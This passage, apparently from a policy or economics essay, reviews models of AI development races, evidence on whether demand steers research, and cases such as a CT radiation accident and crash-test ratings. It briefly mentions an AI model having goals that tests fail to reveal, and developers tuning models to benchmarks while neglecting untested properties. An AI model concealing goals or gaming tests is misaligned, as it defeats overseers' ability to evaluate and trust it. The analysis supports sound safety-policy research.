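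The other important quantity is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. It is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for the team as a disaster. Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

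s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With µ = 1, enmity e = 1 and two teams, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two competing teams both take full precautions and the risk disappears, but with five teams the risk is still 60%.

Customers don't appear in this model, except perhaps as a source of the prize. For commercial rivals, we could interpret enmity, e, as what a company loses by coming second. If several AI companies can be profitable at once, e is low and the race is fairly safe, but e is high if the leader takes nearly all the customers. The structure of demand could therefore affect safety even if customers never think about safety.

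In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, combine racing with ordinary commercial incentives. They accept that customers, liability and regulation give companies reasons to make safe products, and they expect that a company certain to finish first would respond to those reasons. Competition weakens that response because testing takes time. If every company cuts testing, their relative positions stay roughly the same, but their products are riskier.

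They then ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Racing therefore reduces safety only to the minimum set by these other forces, which they think is low in AI.

The argument depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and get a clearer view of the market and the law, and some studies of other industries conclude that moving late is often better. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. They disagree with Tsoy mainly about the size of the first-mover advantage. A travel agency gains little from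 launching its chatbot a month early, while a company that expects the first highly capable AI system to dominate the market may think it has a lot to lose by spending a month on testing.

### Why companies might race towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when more companies split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

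They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that number, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an account of the work published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

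Suppose a company's rivals have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would raise the total risk to 21% by joining the race. Because it faces the 20% risk even if it stays out, it weighs its chance of winning against only the one percentage point it would add. If joining didn't change the total risk, the catastrophe wouldn't affect the decision, however severe it was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result in a model of investment timing, where a loss that falls equally on every player cancels out of the decision.

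This is an unusual kind of externality because the company and its customers are among the victims. Even a company that understood the danger perfectly and cared about its own survival would spend too little on safety. Better information for customers might not help much either, since a customer who refused to buy from one company would face almost the same risk from the others.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the critical number the number of firms falls. In a market with few competitors, UChicago Harris reports, extra resources may improve safety because developers can afford to spend on both speed and safety. Since sales are one source of these resources, the model suggests that strong commercial demand could make a concentrated AI industry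 safer and a crowded one more dangerous, even if customers paid no attention to safety. That is our inference, and it leaves out any new competitors that the sales might attract.

The race models give different results in one special case for how the number of firms affects risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, every firm faces a trade-off between speed and safety, so dividing the same resources among more firms increases risk.

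The models disagree more sharply about whether it is safer for companies to know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is just as high if the teams learn each other's. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time, and a firm has more reason to keep to a slower pace if it can see its rival doing so.

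*Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the models in which firms choose only once. In its own model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Whether they manage to stop depends on what they can observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for unreleased systems by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible, earn profits and create risk only after a delay.

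### Competition for computing power

In the race models, safety competes with speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds a third competing use of resources, serving customers. An AI company can use each chip to serve customers, develop more capable models or do safety research, but only one of these at a time. At the start, 45% of the computing power goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Commercial demand in this model takes computing power from both capability and safety research.

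The scenario covers 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms the best human experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this danger accumulates with each month a model is in use, and part comes with each step up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator chooses how to divide the computing power, subject to a limit on how much service customers lose. In the main case, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth.

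In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the company keeps its original division of computing power. Raising the safety share to 14.8% throughout, with the entire increase taken from customers, lowers this to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51% with the same total loss to customers. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5% halfway through the development of capability. Early work helps more because more of the danger is still ahead, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

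All of these percentages are outputs of the model and depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% and the judgement that stronger safety requirements would cut the risk to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats those requirements as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match, which amounts to assuming that safety research works well. Gan says the numbers are not estimates. The proportional reduction may be more informative, since the plan roughly halves the underlying hazard whether the starting probability is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%. But that result also depends on safety research being as productive as the AI Futures Project's example implies.

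Gan then asks whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. It also delays when the company finishes its capability research and can give those chips to customers. In the main case, customers would then get 95% of computing power, so the delay is a large loss, and taking the extra safety computing from customers now loses less. Taking it from capability research loses less if customers would end up with less than about 63.5% of computing power, or if capability research uses more than about 64% at the start.

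The actual shares fall both above and below that second figure. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's financial statements imply that at least 62% of its spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, did not go to serving paying customers. Those totals include free users and internal use, so capability research could be below 64%. If capability research is above 64%, Gan's rule implies that Anthropic should take extra computing power for safety from it.

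In one week of 2026, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing. Most of the rest presumably went to building models for future customers, so expected demand may do more than current sales to keep computing power from safety research. Gan's model can't be used to predict whether a company would choose a larger safety share by itself, because in the model the regulator chooses the share and the company has no aims of its own.

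Gan compares a fixed division of computing power, chosen in advance, with the best choice by someone who already knows how safety research works. The fixed division does almost as well if safety research has no effect on capability. If safety research also makes models more capable, the probability of catastrophe is about 7 to 11 percentage points higher under the fixed division. Companies also have the most commercial reason to fund this kind of safety research, because it improves their products.

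## Statistical evidence that demand changes what gets invented

Acemoglu's formula and most of the models of AI companies assume that research effort goes where it earns the most. Economists have tested that assumption since the 1960s, mainly on machinery, medicines and energy. Their main difficulty is telling cause from effect, because a good invention also creates its own market.

### Patents that followed investment

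In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Schmookler studied American industries that supply equipment to other industries. The more a customer industry invested, the more patents its suppliers later obtained, according to Dawid, Pellegrino and Vivarelli's account in *The Role of Demand in Fostering Product vs Process Innovation* (2017). For example, a wave of patents on railway equipment would follow a boom in railway building.

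Dawid and colleagues explain why this order of events doesn't show that demand led and invention followed. A patent usually arrives some time after the invention it covers, so a supplier might already have been selling a better or cheaper machine when its customers' investment rose, and received the patent only later. In that case the invention would have caused the investment.

Figures for research spending reduce this problem, because companies pay for research before they have anything new to sell. Kleinknecht and Verspagen used such figures for 46 Dutch sectors in 1990 and found that growth in demand was correlated with growth in research spending. This doesn't prove that demand caused the spending, since a scientific advance could encourage both customers and researchers.

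Scherer repeated Schmookler's test in 1982 and added seven broad technology classes as a rough measure of how much opportunity each field offered inventors. Schmookler's relationship held up, but the regressions explained far more of the variation in patenting once they included the technology classes. Two industries facing equal demand could therefore have very different numbers of patents if one worked in electronics and the other in a field where science had less to offer.

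Dawid and colleagues distinguish inventing new products from finding cheaper ways to make existing ones. In their model and their data on individual firms, past sales raise spending on both, but raise spending on new products more. Cutting costs is profitable in almost any market, while developing a new product is risky and makes sense mainly when demand looks promising.

### Surveys of innovators and what was wrong with them

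Other researchers asked companies where their innovations had come from. In the best-known survey, which Myers and Marquis published in 1969, a technical opportunity was the main factor in only 21% of successful innovations. Market factors came first in 45% and manufacturing factors in 30%, according to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993). Myers and Marquis combined these last two groups and classified three quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. This count is generous because a company can improve its production line without any change in what its customers want. Myers and Marquis also acknowledged that their research was descriptive and did not show causes.

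The survey also covered only successes, so every product in it was one that somebody wanted. Project SAPPHO, reported in 1974, tried to fix this by pairing successful innovations with failed ones. It found that attention to users mattered a great deal. But the two innovations in each pair competed for the same market, so the project was unlikely to include radical inventions that didn't have a market yet. And two of its four leading predictors of success were scientific: the strength of a company's research and its contact with outside scientists.

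A more basic problem was that researchers could disagree about where an innovation began even when they had the same facts. Langrish and colleagues, who studied winners of a British award for industry in 1972, tested this on each other and came up with different answers.

Mowery and Rosenberg's 1979 review covered eight of the studies most often cited as evidence for demand pull. According to Chidamber and Kon, the review's central objection was that all eight confused needs with demand. In economics, demand is how much people will buy at each price. Needs are practically unlimited, so an investigator can find one behind any successful product. For example, people have always wanted a cure for the common cold, so that need can't explain why a drug company starts work on one in a particular year. To show that demand caused an invention, a study would have to show that demand had shifted, so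 that people would buy more than before at the same price.

Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that the studies left out basic research, that some examined the spread of inventions rather than their creation, and that some reached conclusions their own results didn't support. They worried that governments would take the studies as a reason to cut funding for basic science.

Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that innovation needs demand, and denied only that demand was enough or that it governed the process. The confusion affects Schmookler's figures less than the surveys, because his figures record money that customers actually spent. They still don't meet Mowery and Rosenberg's standard, since customers may buy more because an invention has made the product cheaper.

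### Markets that grew for reasons outside science

Later economists looked for changes in demand that inventors could not have caused. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers. They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated the potential market for each one in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000:

M = u₁i₁ + u₂i₂ + …

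Here i₁ is the total income of the first age group, u₁ is the share of that income spent on the drug category, and so on for the other age groups. Acemoglu and Linn kept the spending shares fixed, so a successful new drug could not enlarge its own measured market, which changed only with the number and income of people in each age group.

Suppose the young and the middle-aged each have a total income of 100. The young spend 0.5% of theirs on one type of drug and the middle-aged spend 2%, so the market is 2.5. When many of the young become middle-aged, the incomes change to 80 and 120, and the market grows by 12%, to 2.8. The market for a type of drug with the opposite spending pattern would shrink by 12%. If demand steers research, companies should shift research from the second type to the first.

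A potential market that was 1% larger brought about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and about 3.5% more drugs with an entirely new active ingredient. Actual use of a type of drug also grew by about 4% for every 1% of growth in its potential market, so new drugs arrived roughly in proportion to actual use, which makes these effects less implausible than they look. To check whether the result makes commercial sense, Acemoglu and Linn estimate that a market 2.5% larger attracts one extra drug and brings in about $1.5 billion over 15 years, while developing a drug costs about $800 million.

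Companies seem to have planned for these markets well in advance. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to the size of the market five years later, and research typically begins 10 to 15 years before approval.

Acemoglu and Linn's estimates describe how market size affects the mix of drug research, and they caution that the effect on the total amount of research could be quite different. When they stop adjusting for changes over time that affect all drugs, the estimated response falls from about 4% to 0.2%, although other trends explain part of that drop.

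The result held with controls for public research funding, but it is weaker in some other versions. The response of all non-generic drugs falls to 1.8% if small drug categories count as much as large ones, and to 1.7% if antibiotics are left out. Neither estimate is statistically significant. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* finds a much smaller effect, with a 1% larger market bringing less than 0.5% more new drugs. On that estimate, one additional new drug requires another $1.8 billion in revenue. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

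Changes in government policy provide another test. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, examined three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases more profitable. A 1986 policy protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination. None of the three policies followed a new vaccine against an affected disease, so a scientific advance is unlikely to have prompted them.

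Vaccine research was growing anyway, so Finkelstein used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If trials for an affected disease rose from 0.5 to 2 a year while trials for unaffected diseases rose by 0.3, the estimated effect of the policy would be 1.2 extra trials a year. Finkelstein estimated that the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year for each affected disease, compared with about 0.5 trials a year before the policies. The number of approved vaccines also rose after seven years.

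The response was modest in dollar terms. Companies expected the hepatitis B policy to add $518 million to annual sales and the flu policy to add $98 million, an average of $308 million. A trial cost about $16.2 million, so 1.2 extra trials cost about $19 million, or six cents of research spending for every extra dollar of expected annual sales.

The study covers only six diseases, and vaccine trials increased for only some of them. Companies started no more trials of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines in the late 1990s than in the mid-1980s. The protection from lawsuits also raised profits by cutting costs, so the study doesn't measure the effect of demand alone.

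Demand attracted research whether or not there was much left to improve. The existing hepatitis B vaccine already worked in about 95% of people, so the extra research on it was of little use, and Finkelstein regards the additional trials as companies competing for each other's sales. The flu vaccine of the time was only 58% effective. Finkelstein credits the 1993 policy with a new vaccine that was 85% effective in healthy adults, and values the improvement at more than $4 billion a year.

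*Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) finds that drug research in China increased when companies could expect insurance to cover their products. The effect was larger among Chinese companies, which depend more on the Chinese market.

### Energy prices

Energy efficiency resembles robustness more than a new vaccine does, because it is one property of a product that people buy mainly for other reasons. Acemoglu and Linn describe a 1999 study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners sold at Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, it became much more efficient while its cost changed little. Newell and colleagues argue that the change was a response to higher energy prices.

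In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) looked for the same effect in American patents from 1970 to 1994. The 1999 version of the paper describes 22 technologies, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering waste heat from factories. Popp measured each technology's share of all patent applications so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the result. Patents cite the earlier inventions they relate to, and Popp used these citations to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors in each field.

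Energy prices and useful knowledge both increased patenting strongly. When Popp left out the measure of knowledge, the effect of prices looked smaller than it was, because patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's estimates suggest that research had become less productive as inventors used up the easier ideas, so rising prices no longer led to as many new inventions.

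*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) compares individual companies in the car industry. Carmakers sell in many countries, and fuel costs more in some than in others. Hémous, one of the co-authors, explains in *Green Innovation* (2024) that this made it possible to calculate a separate fuel price for each company. The 2016 paper uses patents from 1978 to 2005, covering 80 countries, andCounts those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

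Companies that faced higher fuel prices tended to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. The fall in dirty patents shows that demand changed the direction of research, not just the amount. However, drivers pay for their own fuel, so they had a reason to care how much a car uses. They had much less reason to care about the damage that exhaust gases do to other people, except where a fuel tax made them pay for it.

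Aghion and colleagues also found the path dependence that appears in Acemoglu's formula. Companies that had worked on dirty technology tended to continue with it, and research by others around them made this more likely. A change in demand then has to overcome the established field's advantage as well as make the new one profitable. If AI research behaves similarly, a company with years of experience making models more capable might need a stronger commercial reason to take up unfamiliar alignment work than a company starting from nothing.

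### Familiar and unfamiliar research

Demand seems to have less influence on the early stages of research. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal tests or patents for the affected vaccines, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. Trials in people increased after only about a year, too soon for the vaccines being tested to have come from new science. Almost all of the increase in the first three years came from companies that already had a vaccine on the market. Finkelstein argues that these companies had set aside workable vaccines, and that the policies made it worthwhile to test them. The data on early research are poorer than the data on trials, so she may have missed a small effect.

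A much larger change in demand came with Medicare Part D, which Congress passed in 2003 to help older Americans pay for prescription drugs. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) compared 129 groups of diseases, some of which are much more concentrated among older people than others. For each standard deviation of additional exposure to the programme, drug development rose by 20.2%. Scientific publications rose by 6.9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

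The response depended on who employed the scientists. Company publications had risen by 22.7% by the tenth year, but the increase was in applied work connected with clinical trials and products. Basic research at companies did not respond, and the 5.8% rise at universities was not statistically significant. Byrski and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier finding by Bhattacharya and Packalen that research does respond to how common a disease is. Scientists may pay more attention to how many people are ill than to how much those people can spend.

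Even within drug development, the extra money went mainly to familiar ideas. Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla found in *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (2014) that most of the new biotechnology products that followed Medicare Part D were for diseases that already had several treatments. They found no increase in products for rare diseases or in products that regulators had chosen for faster review. In *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?* (2022), the same economists measured novelty by counting how often companies had previously used each drug's scientific approach. The response to demand was strongly skewed towards approaches already in use. As a partial exception, their *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation* (2020) reports some evidence of new combinations of approaches.

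This seems to conflict with Acemoglu and Linn, who found that the number of drugs with new active ingredients responded to market size about as strongly as the number of other drugs. The two results are compatible if a company can find a new molecule by following a well-known approach, because a count of new ingredients would then overstate how much new science a larger market produces.

Gregory Nemet reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 study of wind power in California. Inventors filed fewer highly cited patents as policies to increase demand became stronger. Highly cited patents are usually ones that other inventors found useful, so the decline suggests that the larger market favoured small improvements to existing designs. However, the study covers only one technology, and the same pattern could appear if engineers had already settled on a good design when the policies took effect.

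### A study that finds no demand pull

The strongest statistical evidence against demand pull covers a much larger part of the economy. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, Hötte (2023) studied 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012. She mapped the network of goods that industries sell to each other and the network of citations between their patents. If demand pulls invention, an industry whose market grows should patent more in the next five-year period, but none of Hötte's measures of the market predicted an increase in patenting.

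The evidence for technology push was stronger. Industries produced more patents after patenting rose in the industries whose inventions they built on. In the most complete version of the analysis, a 1% rise in that earlier patenting was associated with about 0.26% more patents, although the estimate is only weakly significant. Sales also grew after advances in these source industries.

Other studies of whole economies have had different results. Geroski and Walters, cited by Dawid and colleagues, found that rising output in Britain led to more innovation and patents, but found no sign that innovation or patents raised output.

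Hötte's result is easier to reconcile with the studies of cars and drugs. She tests whether a growing industry produces more patents in total, while Aghion and colleagues test which patents a company produces. If a car industry switched from petrol engines to electric motors but filed the same number of patents, their analysis would show a great deal of demand pull and hers would show none. Sales in Hötte's data also grow for any reason, including better technology, whereas the drug studies isolate growth that science did not cause.

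Matching patents to industries can also distort the counts. Fastener, button and pin manufacturing ranks among the top ten industries for patents, probably because its industry code matches almost 50 patent classes, about five times the average. Hötte also notes that patents are more useful for studying radical inventions than for studying how technology spreads.

### What carries over to AI research

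The best-supported lesson is that demand moves effort among projects that companies already know how to attempt. For example, an AI company might have a method that makes its assistant more resistant to prompt injection but also slower. If customers began to pay for that protection, the company could finish testing the method and release it within months, much as the vaccine makers did with products they already had. But researchers don't yet have a reliable method for finding out whether a model has goals that tests fail to reveal, and the drug studies give little reason to expect that higher sales alone would produce one.

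But the drug studies may understate how much demand can influence AI research. Drug companies get much of their basic science from universities, where demand had little effect, while a large part of AI research takes place inside companies. AI revenue has also grown far more than vaccine sales did after Finkelstein's three policies, and she leaves open whether larger incentives would influence basic research. Even so, demand may not produce new alignment methods, since basic research inside drug companies did not respond to it either.

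Whether demand comes before or after a breakthrough may also matter. According to a 1984 study by Walsh that Hötte cites, radical breakthroughs in the chemical industry created new markets, and demand in those markets then encouraged smaller improvements. Language models fit this pattern fairly well. Technical advances made useful chatbots possible, and paying customers then gave companies reasons to make them faster, more accurate and better at following instructions. A breakthrough in alignment could also create its own market, but that demand would follow the breakthrough and would not necessarily have caused it.

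Surveys in which businesses say they want trustworthy AI show a need, in Mowery and Rosenberg's terms, rather than demand. Evidence of demand would be customers paying more for a safer model or leaving a supplier whose model was less safe. How far buyers have done this for safety features in other industries is a separate question, because fuel bills are much easier to see than most hazards.

Measuring the response would also be harder in AI. A drug treats a particular disease, so economists can tell which market it belongs to, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions may serve both alignment and ordinary product development. Patent counts are a poor measure of either kind of work. Popp points out that companies in some industries rely on secrecy because a patent would reveal too much to competitors. An AI company that finds a better training method can keep it private, publish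 it in a paper or build it into its next product, none of which would appear in a patent count.

Figures on staff and computing power would be more useful, especially from before and after a change in demand unrelated to technical progress. A government could create such a change by suddenly requiring its suppliers to meet a standard for one kind of robustness. Economists could then compare research on that property with research on similar properties the rule did not cover.

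## How other industries handled hazards that buyers could not see

Restaurants and makers of medical scanners, cars and software have all sold products with hazards that customers could not judge. A patient in a scanner, for example, can't feel the radiation. In several of these industries, an accident or a published test later made the hazard visible. How the businesses acted before and afterwards gives some idea of how AI companies might respond if their customers learned more about hidden failures.

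### A radiation accident in Los Angeles

A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines X-rays from many angles into detailed pictures of the inside of the body. A chest CT scan uses about 350 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray. On 8 October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The hospital had introduced the error a year earlier, when it changed a scanner's settings to give doctors a better view of blood flow. The *New York Times* later published more than 20 articles about medical radiation, and the FDA learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

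In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) used the accident to study whether companies invent different things when a product starts to look more dangerous. Demand changed because of a hospital's mistake rather than a new technique.

The US patent office sorts inventions for radiation diagnosis into 140 narrow subclasses. Eight cover radiation safety, such as shielding or control of exposure. Of the patents applied for between 2005 and 2015, 234 were in these eight subclasses and 4,328 were in the other 132. Galasso and Luo used difference-in-differences to compare the change in patenting in the safety subclasses with the change in the others. A recession or tighter hospital budgets should have affected both groups, so the effect would mostly cancel out.

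After the accident, each safety subclass gained 1.78 more patents a year than the 1.63 predicted from the comparison group, a difference of about 110%. The percentage is large partly because there had been so little safety patenting, and the increase amounts to roughly 14 extra patents a year across all eight subclasses. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2009. The gap then widened gradually and became statistically significant only in 2013.

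The 110% may be too high. Many organisations patent both safety features and other features, and 37 of them filed 87% of the safety patents. If they moved engineers from image quality to safety, the comparison would count the move twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared safety patents with patents for medical implants and for devices that don't use X-rays, such as ultrasound machines, and found increases of 56% to 87%. Their strictest version left out every organisation that patented both radiation safety and implants. This removed more than half of the safety patents, but the increase was still 36%.

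Safety work grew in amount and as a share of the total. Patenting on the scanners' other features stayed about level throughout, so there is little sign that safety work displaced other research.

A patented invention may never reach hospitals, so Galasso and Luo also counted the applications that makers file with the FDA before selling a new device. Applications for 19 types of diagnostic device that emit radiation rose by about 30% relative to those for 1,458 other types of medical device, although this estimate falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Most of the increase came from applications whose summaries contained the word "dose".

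### What hospitals started to ask for

Scanner makers had known about the radiation all along. Two industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that before the 2009 accident, doctors mainly wanted to "see more stuff", and controlling the dose came second. Many doctors didn't know how serious the risk was. In a 2002 survey, only 9% of emergency physicians and 47% of radiologists believed that CT scans raised a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. In a 2012 survey, almost all the physicians who responded knew that a CT scan of the head might cause cancer. The surveys covered different doctors, and some of the change could have come before the accident.

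Hospitals' actions are better evidence than doctors' statements. Among older Americans with Medicare, the number of high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to comparable procedures with little or no radiation. But hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Fear alone could explain the fall in procedures, but the upgrades suggest that buyers also became willing to pay for safer machines.

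Manufacturers made some easy changes, such as displaying the dose on the screen or warning the operator when it passed a limit. Other changes required a different way of producing the image. The standard method needs more radiation to give a sharper image. Iterative reconstruction instead starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, which can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. The revived version was still slower, and radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to its unusually smooth images. Hospitals had little reason to accept these drawbacks until they cared about the dose.

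Regulation doesn't explain the revival well, because the FDA's recommendations to manufacturers covered only the easy changes. Computers had become much faster since the 1970s, which probably helped. General Electric and Siemens were already including iterative reconstruction in products in 2010, so some of the development must have begun before the accident. As with the vaccines that Finkelstein studied, demand seems to have produced results fastest when companies already had the ideas.

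The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* adds that large manufacturers introduced more new products in response than small ones did, and adopted the more radical technique sooner. Siemens responded even though the FDA's investigation had not involved its scanners. An accident with one company's product can therefore raise demand for safety across an industry.

In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, fear of a product makes research on safer versions more profitable and research on riskier versions less profitable. Total research is likely to rise if existing products are much less safe than science allows, but it may fall if they are already about as safe as anyone knows how to make them. An AI accident caused by a goal that tests had failed to reveal could reduce research in this way, because customers might use less AI and developers might have no shelved safety technique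 to revive.

### Crash tests and the side that nobody tested

Buyers can also learn about a hazard from a test, without waiting for an accident. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that American insurers founded, crashes cars into barriers and publishes ratings from "poor" to "good". By 2012 almost every model was earning a good rating in its older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS then added a harder one, the small overlap test, in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier, on the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had since changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

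That count has no control group, and cars might have improved anyway. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) describes a better comparison, in which the barrier hit the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all been rated good on the driver's side. Only one would have been rated good on the passenger's side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the passenger's side caved in by up to 13 inches more than the driver's side had.

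Both sides of a car have the same maker and the same buyers, so the test is the most plausible reason for the larger differences between them. Results from the older test support this. Countries that drive on the left run it on the other side of the car, and the two SUVs that IIHS checked, including the RAV4, did well on both sides. Some of the gap has innocent explanations, since IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may strengthen that side anyway. But passengers also needed protection, as more than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in frontal crashes in 2014.

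IIHS responded by also rating the passenger's side and requiring at least an acceptable result there for its top award in 2018. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported that ten midsize cars earned a good rating in the new programme. An AI developer that trains a model to do well on a public benchmark faces the same temptation as the carmakers. A new benchmark could correct this in the same way, but only if somebody thinks to test the neglected property.

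The structural changes seem to have saved lives. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The underlying study, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. It could still overstate the benefit if careful drivers are more likely to choose well-rated cars.

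Under a simple rating system, a manufacturer whose car already qualifies for the top rating gets no credit for making it safer. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, used sales and crash data to simulate what buyers would do if they saw a precise safety score instead of a few broad grades. In the simulation, buyers switched to safer cars and deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. The estimate depends on how manufacturers respond, because a carmaker just below a threshold has a strong reason to reach it and would lose that reason under a continuous score. Liu and colleagues think this effect is too small to cancel the gain.

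All these ratings concern the people inside the car. A heavier car protects its own occupants but endangers everyone else. Research cited in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. Crash ratings exclude weight by design. Including it would describe a buyer's own risk more accurately, but Duong and Scott estimate that buyers would then choose heavier cars, and would add about another 7 pounds for every 100 pounds that the average car on the road gained. The immediate cost to other people, in traffic deaths, could reach $215 million.

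More accurate information would therefore make this externality worse. Something similar could happen with AI if a rating measured only how well a model served its own user.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed result

Restaurant hygiene is a useful case because inspectors had measured it for years before customers saw the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grades, and the first grade cards went up in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

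*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants received hygiene grade cards months before others for reasons unrelated to their business. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants that had to display an A earned about 5.7% more than before, while those with a B earned 0.7% more and those with a C earned 1% less. The average restaurant with an A gained nearly $15,000 a year in revenue.

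After allowing for changes in how inspectors marked, Jin and Leslie found that scores also rose, by 4.4 points or 5.3%. Where cities let restaurants choose whether to display the card, scores rose by 3.25 points. Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors might still have become more generous once a low grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

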